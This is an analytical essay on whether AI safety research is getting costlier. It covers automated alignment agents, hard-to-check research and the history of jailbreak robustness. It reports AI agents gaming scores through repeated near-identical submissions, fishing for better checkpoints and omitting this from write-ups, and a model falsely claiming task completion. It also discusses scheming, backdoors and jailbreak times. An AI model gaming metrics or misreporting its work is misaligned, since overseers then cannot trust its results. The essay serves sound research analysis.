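The alignment team at the research group Arcadia Impact saw similar behaviour in independent runs, described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In these runs, groups of four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results. In one run the score rose in steady steps, and the researcher in charge thought it had gone well. Closer inspection showed that one agent had decided the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions to exploit that noise. Such submissions make late progress look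 better than it is, so the real returns may shrink even faster than the score curves show.

### How returns shrink within a run

In the August runs, the best score rose quickly at first and then more slowly. On average, agents reached about 80 per cent of their final score with the first quarter of the methods they tried, so each later point took about twelve times as many attempts as each earlier one.

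This slowdown is at least as steep as the logarithmic law predicts. In a run of 150 methods, a score that grew as the logarithm of the number tried would reach about 72 per cent of its final value in the first quarter. Under a square-root law, it would reach 50 per cent. On sycophancy, the first 150 methods closed 23.3 per cent of the headroom, and the rest of the run raised this only to 26.4 per cent. That is too far below a perfect score for the slowdown to be explained by the flattening that occurs as any curve nears the maximum.

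Results on the separate Petri audit also flattened. For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. For deception, the middle-ranked method did as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure, and they can't tell whether the returns stop or continue at a logarithmic rate. The small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn in 30 minutes of training.

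Later gains took more resources, mainly because more attempts failed to beat the record. Methods also became more complex over the course of every run. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones were not consistently better. This growth in complexity resembles the escalation in equipment that Rescher described, but the later methods didn't need more powerful equipment because every method had the same limit on training time.

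An experiment in which Chen and colleagues restricted the agents' tools is a better parallel to Rescher's account. Agents working on sycophancy that could use only ordinary training on examples, with any data they could construct, never closed more than 4.5 per cent of the headroom, even though they proposed more methods than any other group. Adding one technique, in which a model learns to match a frozen copy of itself, raised the maximum to 18.7 per cent, and making every technique available raised it to 26.4 per cent. Each set of tools seems to have reached discovery saturation at a different level, although Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once.

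The limit also depended on how the agents searched. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used one published technique. When another model let through only proposals it rated as surprising, the agents closed 34 per cent of the headroom, up from 23 per cent without the filter. The original search had therefore levelled off before the agents exhausted the ways to raise the score. However, the more novel method did worse on the Petri audit, so its higher score may not mean a safer model.

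Progress in the week-long runs differed between the two models. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the score was 11.2 after two hours, 17.1 after a day and 21.6 on the last day. It rose by about 1.7 points with each doubling of the time, and at that rate reaching 50 would take more than 100,000 weeks. On the larger model, agents gained almost as much over the next couple of days as they had on the first day, reaching 38.7, but then made no progress in the last 80 hours, over 112 submissions.

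Some submissions scored higher but made the model less useful. One submission for the smaller model scored 48, and Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 submissions rejected in that run, 69 had this fault. Improving safety alone still took fairly little effort, but improving it without making the model less helpful now took a lot.

### Do the problems get harder, or do the agents run out of ideas?

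Progress would slow somewhat even if the problem never became harder. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Agents Slow Down* for someone who repeatedly attempts a problem from scratch and keeps the best result. They measure quality with an Elo rating, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 points, so quality grows with the logarithm of effort, whatever the problem.

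Liu and colleagues compared this baseline with four AI agents on 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning. The agents often improved faster than the baseline at first, because they could learn from earlier attempts, but fell behind it with larger budgets. The best human contestants in long programming competitions kept improving and overtook the agents within days. A flat curve may therefore be due more to the agent than to the problem. The eight-hour limit in the August experiment also matters more as a result, because people appear to have their greatest advantage over longer periods.

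Other studies of AI research agents also suggest diminishing returns. In *ResearchGym* (2026), progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, as agents lost track of their work and used more computing on retries. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents given more computing used it to refine their initial strategy, which worked on easier tasks but soon reached a limit on harder ones. The formula in *AIRA_2* (2026) also has diminishing returns to both time and the number of agents, but these are built into the formula, so its fit to the data is weak evidence for them.

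The AARs slowed down even though each new attempt began in a fresh session with notes on earlier results, which gave them some protection against losing track.

Progress doesn't always slow smoothly. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes four three-day runs, most of which produced small adjustments with little or no benefit. In one, an agent found an idea well into the run that cut an error measure by 99.5 per cent. A funder who stopped every run at the first plateau would save money on most of them but miss that result. In an unusually successful run at Arcadia Impact, the agents reached the top of the scoring scale almost at once, then made up harder tests and found a better solution, so the plateau came from the original test.

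### Cost escalation at a lower price

Within a single run, the evidence is consistent with costs that escalate, but at a lower level. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960, not counting graphics processors. If they earn 80 per cent of their final score with the first $240, each percentage point costs $3 in that stretch and $36 in the rest of the run. The rise is steep, but $36 still pays for less than fifteen minutes of a researcher's time.

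The value of the lower price depends on how long the rise continues. An hour of an agent's work is about 37 times cheaper than an hour of a researcher's. If the two hours were equally productive, that saving would buy only about one and a half extra findings under Rescher's base-10 law. So a low hourly price alone can't make it affordable to eliminate a persistent failure such as sycophancy.

Repairing a new failure is different from making further progress on an old one. Each of the ten repairs began with the same team size and time limit, and nothing in the results suggests that the tenth cost more than the first. For failures of this kind, the total cost might grow roughly in proportion to their number. But Chen and colleagues selected well-studied failures that already had several good benchmarks, and models with plenty of room to improve. Any field makes easy discoveries like these first,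 and without a benchmark, an agent has no score to improve.

The experiments don't yet show a reversal, because the agent, the model being repaired and the score all changed between March and August. The March and August experiments both covered sycophancy, but A3's result was a failure rate on one outside test, while the AARs' was a geometric mean over several benchmarks on a different model. A proper test would give each new generation of agents a fresh set of failures and record how much they spend to close, say, half of the headroom on every benchmark.

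Such a test would also need problems where each attempt takes longer. Agents could make 150 attempts because each one trained a small model for half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability where failures appear only over days of work. If every attempt took two days, five agents would need about 15 days to try the 38 methods that now produce four-fifths of the gain, and another month and a half to finish the run.

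## Studies of safety research that is hard to check

Anthropic's automated researchers could try 150 repairs for a single failure because a program scored every attempt. Much of safety research has no such program. When a problem is hard to check, only experts can judge whether a result is good, and they make mistakes and disagree.

A team's choice of what to study is hard to check because nobody runs the projects it turned down, so the team can't learn whether one of them would have been better. Conceptual work is also hard to check, because an argument about what a future AI system might want can be careful and persuasive even when no experiment today could show it to be false. Research on supervising AI systems whose outputs people can't judge has the same difficulty. To find out whether a supervision method catches bad outputs, researchers need to know which outputs are bad, and if they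 could reliably tell, they would hardly need the method.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, although few people could write down the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks cause problems when human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up this idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

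The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they judge results by a metric. In ordinary science, people argue over what an experiment means, but their interpretations make predictions that others can test. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people think and argue but never get to see the answer. Carlsmith groups a lot of alignment research with ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He worries more about the conceptual part, which includes overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe.

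Research can also move from one category to another. Carlsmith notes that as AI systems have improved, researchers have become able to test ideas about deceptive models that they could previously only debate. Changes in AI systems usually add to the work of safety research, but here they make some old questions easier to settle.

### Proving a theorem and finding the right one

Theoretical work on alignment includes both crisp tasks and conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a crisp task, while Carlsmith counts formalizing alignment concepts as conceptual research. AI has made proving results far less work, as its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture showed, but Subhash Khot had already stated the conjecture in 2002.

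In alignment, the hard part is often choosing the right statement to prove. One proposal for supervising powerful systems is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Suppose a theorist proves that the honest side wins whenever the judge decides each small step correctly. A computer can check the proof, but not whether real judges meet that condition. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current methods of this kind assume they do. If the assumption is false, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the systems people want to supervise.

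When proofs take less work, theorists can find a good statement to prove more easily, because they discover the bad ones sooner. Someone might define an honest system as one that never asserts anything it believes to be false. A theorem prover could quickly show that a system that never answers satisfies this definition. The theorist then has to recognise that this isn't what people want from an honest system and try again. Each failed definition takes less work than it used to, but nobody has measured how many a theorist goes through before finding a useful one, or whether that number is growing.

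### Judging research proposals

Choosing between proposals is one of the few hard-to-check skills that researchers have turned into a test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, which measures how often a model picks the same proposal as an experienced researcher.

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a question that could have prompted each proposal. After adding some questions of their own and discarding weak ones, they kept 45, and Opus wrote three new proposals for each. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set alone, then revised their scores after discussing it in pairs.

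Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent among revised preferences that researchers reported holding with strong confidence. It reached 83 per cent when the researcher's scores for the two proposals also differed by at least two points, but this condition cut the number of comparisons from 58 to 18. To get more comparisons, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 per cent of the final labels.

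Those labels took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the benchmark. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid in its experiment on alignment failures, each pair would cost about $150, not counting the work of writing the proposals and designing the test. A program that scores a repaired chatbot can run thousands of times for less than that.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, but this score may overstate its skill. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on only 92 pairs, so even if every model's preferences were unrelated to the researchers', the highest score would be around 60 per cent on average. There is some evidence of real skill, however. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it did more reasoning, and it rose by the same amount when the model had to score one proposal at a time.

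Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about a quarter of the other 18. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to concentrate on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from a specific bias that developers may be able to correct.

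Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both are among the leaders on general tests of what AI agents can do.

An obvious objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had long enough to judge the proposals carefully. Each researcher had about six minutes to read and score a proposal and another four to discuss it. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens for a typical comparison. They also had no discussion partner, and discussion was partly why the researchers did better than chance. It is fairer to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

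More time would probably settle some of the disagreements, but not most of them. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and found that 17 per cent of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9 per cent because one didn't know of earlier work. Spending an afternoon on each proposal might remove both causes. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21 per cent from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Researchers who have worked in the field for years still disagree about these questions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts and can't show whether the experts were right.

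### Giving an agent the whole project

Most of the work in research comes after someone has chosen a proposal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

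Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for graphics processors. The agents read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little human help, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

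The agents' early ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own first attempts, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped six approaches within fourteen hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the detector it had failed to build was impossible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called its conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

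Both agents finished with more than half of their usage budget unspent, so money did not hold them back. They also had plenty of criticism. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues warn that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviews are therefore weak evidence that models can already judge research better than they can do it.

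Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They did repeat the tabular project with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the company's own agent software. The model spent most of its $3,000 trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly, and the money ran out in just over two days. The result had much the same faults as the original.

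*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique that improved a model as much as one from a recent paper, which they were not meant to have seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying techniques it already had. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the recent paper but still didn't fully match its result.

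Epoch AI's task had an automatic score, so a lack of feedback can't explain the failure. Anthropic's automated researchers also worked towards a score and beat every human idea they were compared with, but the people who proposed those ideas had only eight hours and couldn't run experiments. Epoch AI set a higher standard by using a technique that its inventors had developed and tested until it was worth publishing. A measurable goal may therefore be enough for agents to find good variations on known methods but not a substantially new method.

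The agents in the two studies misled people in different ways. Epoch AI's agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and one described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out. In the other study, which used reviewers instead of a score, Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, only dense and heavily hedged prose. Hedging is less dishonest than fishing for a good score, but an expert still has to spend days working out what such a paper has established.

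### Errors that pass review

Everyone involved could see that these papers had failed, but Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about research that looks successful and is wrong. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps produce a safety assessment of the next, and no AI is trying to sabotage the work. The assessment has to estimate how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can safely test this by giving the system a chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they prove.

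They give several reasons why people would miss more errors in an AI's research than in a colleague's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could read the name. And AI systems can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

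Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose an assessment starts from even odds that a model is scheming, and that ten papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 5 per cent. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change it, however cheap the paper was. Lowering the probability further requires a different kind of evidence, and someone must first notice that the papers share a theory.

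In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They also expect supervision to get harder as agents design more elaborate experiments and models become capable of misbehaving in more ways.

This argument is about what could happen, and little measurement supports it so far. Current models do make false claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible coding task in 29 per cent of samples, but they accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Showing that AI research contains more undetected errors than human research would require planting known errors in both and comparing how many of them reviewers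 find. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which one team hides mistakes in a collection of papers and another tries to find them.

### Making judgement cheaper

Carlsmith also treats evaluation as a potential bottleneck, but he is more hopeful. He says evaluation is important because developers can use evaluators' judgments to train a model or, without training, to try different approaches and keep what works. When those judgments are poor, a model may learn to flatter its evaluators or exploit their mistakes, or the evaluators may be unable to assess its work.

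People partly avoid this problem with human colleagues by trusting them. A researcher who knows that a colleague is careful and wants the right answer doesn't recheck every line. Carlsmith points out that evidence of these traits is harder to get for an AI, so reviewers have to rely more on the work itself. An AI's paper can therefore take more work to check than an equally good paper by a human colleague, even if it took almost no effort to write.

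His main answer is to automate the measurable research first and use it to evaluate everything else better. AI systems that are good at experiments could test thousands of ways to help people judge difficult work, and could study how models behave in areas where their answers are hard to check. Researchers can run some of these tests by asking non-experts to supervise work that an expert can mark. If one such method worked widely, it would make every later judgement easier, and so help more than a single easily produced finding.

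A method that works on problems with known answers may not work on problems without them. For example, splitting a large question into smaller ones may leave some that are no easier. Someone would still have to judge how much we can learn about a strong model from an experiment on a weak one. Carlsmith himself doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate a new string theory paper, however finely an organiser divided the task.

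Another option is to train models directly on expert judgement. Baig and colleagues suggest using their benchmark to test whether such training has worked, and its 92 pairs are too few to train on anyway. When they showed models examples of researchers' preferences, some models improved, but the models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training on approval also has the weakness that Bowkis and colleagues describe, since a model that perfectly imitates its judges will share their blind spots. They consider instead training models to predict the results of experiments. Those predictions can be checked against the actual results, but a model that predicts well may not be able to design a good experiment.

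Other sciences also produce work that is hard to check, which is a reason for some optimism. Companies want AI systems that can judge a product design or a new approach to treating cancer, so they have strong commercial reasons to make models better at fuzzy tasks. Carlsmith expects safety research to benefit, but he warns that methods good enough for other fields might not be good enough for alignment, where mistakes may matter more. He adds that the methods could arrive too late if AI learns to speed up its own development before it learns to do biology well.

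Conceptual research has an advantage over biology because it doesn't require waiting for experiments. Carlsmith already finds AI models decent at philosophy, and thinks conceptual work could be easier to automate than laboratory science. He is also cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good at alignment research as the best human experts without major conceptual advances that they cannot test. If he is right, people could leave the problems whose solutions are hardest to check until these systems can help.

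### A cost that has not yet fallen

None of these studies tracks the cost of successive findings, so none can show that hard-to-check research is getting more expensive. They do show that in 2026 AI had not yet made it much cheaper to complete such research without human direction. Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced no acceptable papers in two attempts, so their results can't be used to estimate what an acceptable paper would cost or whether the next one would cost more.

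Even the claim that AI hasn't reduced the effort this research takes needs qualifying. The agents did the engineering, which takes up much of a researcher's time, and the literature reviews impressed both authors. Neither study tested having a researcher steer the agent, for example by stopping it from abandoning a good idea after five hours or telling it to use a better data set. That arrangement might already reduce the effort needed to produce hard-to-check findings, but nobody has measured the effect.

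There are reasons to expect the cost of safety research to rise. Bowkis and colleagues forecast that supervision will get harder. Cheap AI proposals also add to what experts have to read, and false findings can outnumber genuine ones when new findings are scarce and the checker does not improve. In Baig and colleagues' data, stricter standards made each usable comparison about three times as expensive, until the team found another way to pair the proposals. This was a rise in the cost of reliable judgements in one small data set, and it does not establish a trend in the cost of discoveries.

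Researchers could measure the trend by repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test with each new generation of models. Each round would need fresh unpublished papers of similar difficulty and a record of the full cost of every accepted result, including failed attempts and the days experts spent grading. Two papers per generation wouldn't be enough, because expert judgments can vary widely. When NeurIPS had separate committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. With judges that inconsistent, detecting a real fall in cost could take dozens of papers, each with an author willing to spend days grading an AI's attempt at the same question.

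## The record on resisting attacks

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave well on inputs designed to make it fail. Researchers have worked on it longer than on almost any other AI safety problem, so it is the best place to look for a long-run trend in costs. Early work dealt with spam that slipped past email filters. From about 2013, the field concentrated on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong label.

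### A decade of small image changes

This problem was unusually well defined. A typical rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3 per cent, and a defence succeeded if the classifier still gave the right label. The models were small, the rule stayed fixed, and anyone could compute the score. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes the problem as largely unsolved.

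For years, published scores overstated how well many defences worked. A defence's score depends on which attacks its designers try, so a useless defence can score well on a weak test. In 2017 almost nobody tested a defence against attacks tailored to it. About a third of papers did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then examined thirteen defences that had passed peer review at leading machine-learning conferences, and got past every one (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Most of the thirteen added no protection. The team had chosen the defences for variety before knowing the results. The designers of twelve accepted the findings, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

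The testers used well-known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. The earlier tests had lacked a close study of each defence to work out where it might fail. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences, so each needed its own investigation, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated.

This makes robustness harder to grade than it appears. A program can score a defence against known attacks, but people want to know whether it will withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. The effort needed to publish a defence held steady, but none of the thirteen defences in this sample withstood a proper test.

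It is harder to say whether costs were rising. Adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked images along with their correct labels, was one real advance that came early. Many later papers added a new defence on top of it, and Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Rising costs would explain an early success followed by years of poor returns, but so would a single very hard problem, and there are too few genuine findings to tell which explanation is right.

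### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Most researchers in the field now study language models, and Rando and colleagues argue that this has made matters worse. They warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. (Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both this paper and the 2020 one, so the two are not independent verdicts.)

The new problems are less clearly defined. A classifier that labels a cat as guacamole has clearly made a mistake, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expertise struggle to judge whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may type, so the 8-in-255 rule has no counterpart.

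Defences are harder to build without such a limit. For images, researchers could prove that certain defences would withstand every change within the limit. They could also use a program to search for the most damaging change, which it did better than people. When Rando and colleagues wrote, human experts were still finding stronger attacks on language models than programs could, so developers trained their models mainly against attacks that somebody had already thought of.

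Evaluation has also become less reliable. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence contains a filter similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. AI companies also often update their models without announcing it, so other teams can't repeat earlier tests.

### Which of these is cost escalation?

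Much of this record reflects a change in the problems researchers are trying to solve. The clearest case is machine unlearning, which originally meant removing the influence of a single training example from a model, a problem that has exact solutions. With language models, the term has come to mean removing a whole subject, such as knowledge of bioweapons, while preserving the rest of biology. Researchers took on a much more ambitious problem, but the original one didn't get more expensive.

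Jailbreaks, inputs that get past a language model's safeguards, have a similar history. Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. They accept that this may be true and recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding return to narrow, well-defined versions. That would also make costs easier to measure, because the problem would stay the same.

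Some of the increase in cost comes directly from the size of the models being studied. To study backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone plants through a model's training data, researchers would compare a model trained on clean data with one trained on tampered data. This is affordable with a small classifier, but a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so most laboratories can't afford the same comparison. Rescher attributed growing equipment bills to cheap findings running out, whereas larger models raise the cost of this research whether or not that has happened.

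Without automatic search, tests that once needed computing time came to need skilled people's time, which is much harder to get in large amounts.

### How long experts need to get past safeguards

The best evidence of progress comes from professional testers who try to break models' safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get past the second's.

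Part of the gain shown by that ratio comes from closing known holes, because the expert used an already public weakness on the first model but had to discover a new one for the second. If someone published the new weakness before the company fixed it, the next attacker might need only minutes.

Later results come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, and from reports on two OpenAI models in The Decoder and in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Kahn, 2026).

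| Model tested | Kind of misuse | Expert time to get past safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading models, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, six months on | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| Model in Davies's talk, 2025 | Biological | 5 hours |
| Same model | Other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often "within hours" |

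After the first jump, the times stop rising, but the rows aren't strictly comparable. In 2025 safeguards were much weaker outside biology, so six hours for cyberattacks may mean that good protection had spread to a second kind of misuse. The testers of GPT-5.6 Sol also had privileged access to the system, which probably made them faster than ordinary users would be. And if testers get better tools every year, they can do more in an hour than earlier testers could.

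FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions in July 2026 and measured the cost of breaking each one. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while the attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The UK institute had got past GPT-5.6 Sol earlier that month. Both results could be right, because OpenAI had worked on repairs since then and outsiders lack the institute's privileged access.

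Model capability explains little of these differences. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. It attributes the rest mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so the companies with the weakest safeguards could improve a good deal without new research findings.

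The institute has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Rando and colleagues expected something like this. They think the field may be getting better at making the average attack fail, but they saw hardly any improvement in withstanding the worst attack.

### The attacker's cost and the researcher's cost

When a safeguard takes longer to break, attacking it costs more, but that doesn't show how much the defenders spent. At Anthropic's rate of $150 an hour for researchers, the attacker's cost rose from $25 for 10 minutes of expert time to $1,050 for seven hours. Protection became cheaper per hour of attacker time if the company behind the second model spent ten times as much on safeguards as the company behind the first, but more expensive if it spent a hundred times as much. Without those budgets, we can't tell from the fortyfold gain whether defensive research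 has escalating costs.

The unit of progress matters here as much as it did for computer chips. The field made more than five findings in six months if each doubling of the attacker's time counts as one. The count is zero if a finding requires a system with no universal jailbreak, since the institute has yet to find such a system in its tests.

Testers, however, have to do the same work as criminals to find the next flaw in a well-defended model, so the successful defence also made this kind of safety finding take about 40 times as much effort. This increase is a by-product of progress, but it is also a nuisance, because a company has to find the remaining flaws before it can repair them.

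AI agents could undo much of the gain. Anthropic's automated researchers cost about $4 an hour in model usage. If an agent could match an expert hour for hour, seven hours of its work would cost $28, almost the same as the cost of the 10 minutes of human time that the weaker model required. But defenders could run the same agents and find the flaws first. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace, whom Kahn quotes, worries that discovery is speeding up while defence still depends on people deciding what matters and what they can repair.

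Automated researchers have also made progress on defence, achieving two-thirds of the possible improvement on jailbreak benchmarks. But these benchmarks don't tailor their attacks to the defence being tested, and tests with the same flaw misled the image researchers before 2018.

Repairs have a similar limitation. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cyber safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, which forced Anthropic to disable the model for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That is quick for one technique, but as Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, told Fortune about the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks,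 a patch blocks the specific attacks that testers found and leaves the rest of the category open. If each repair covers only one attack, defenders have to keep making repairs for as long as attackers find new attacks.

### What safeguards cost to run

A research finding has a one-time cost, but many safeguards cost money every time someone uses the model. The strongest systems add monitoring models that check conversations for harmful content. If the monitors use 5 per cent as much computing as the main model, they add 5 per cent to the company's computing bill for as long as they run, and a second layer of the same size adds another 5 per cent.

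Filters also inconvenience users by refusing harmless requests. Suppose 10 requests in a million are malicious, and a filter catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest. It stops about 10 malicious requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting might catch the remaining 1 per cent of malicious requests but block thousands more harmless ones. Rando and colleagues point out that a model that refuses everything is safe but useless.

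This trade-off gives a reason to expect more legitimate requests to be refused as safeguards spread to other kinds of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that categories of misuse with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend. Few people need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, whereas programmers look for software flaws every day, often to fix them. A company that starts with biology and then turns to cyberattacks has done the easier part first. The cyberattack filter may take no more research than the biology filter but still block far more legitimate requests.

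A robustness score alone can hide how often a model refuses harmless requests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore scores models both on answering harmless requests and on refusing harmful ones, including when users try to get around the refusals.

### Late 2026

The newest models still sometimes fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, it was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on Astra and 12 on Neon. Real attempts aren't, since attackers learn from failure and companies ban suspicious users, but a low failure rate per attempt still doesn't make a model secure against a persistent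 attacker.

The definition problem may be partly easing. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the scale rates jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. A shared scale would at least let researchers compare the cost of finding jailbreaks of similar severity.

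Even an unbreakable safeguard on a company's own servers would lose value as open-weight models catch up, because anyone can download one and cheaply remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open models had about the same cyber skills as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. At the midpoints of these ranges, a perfect cyber safeguard would now give society about 5.5 months to prepare instead of 8, so the same research would achieve roughly a third less.

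On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the company he runs, had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that these filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Separately, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, according to the reasons quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

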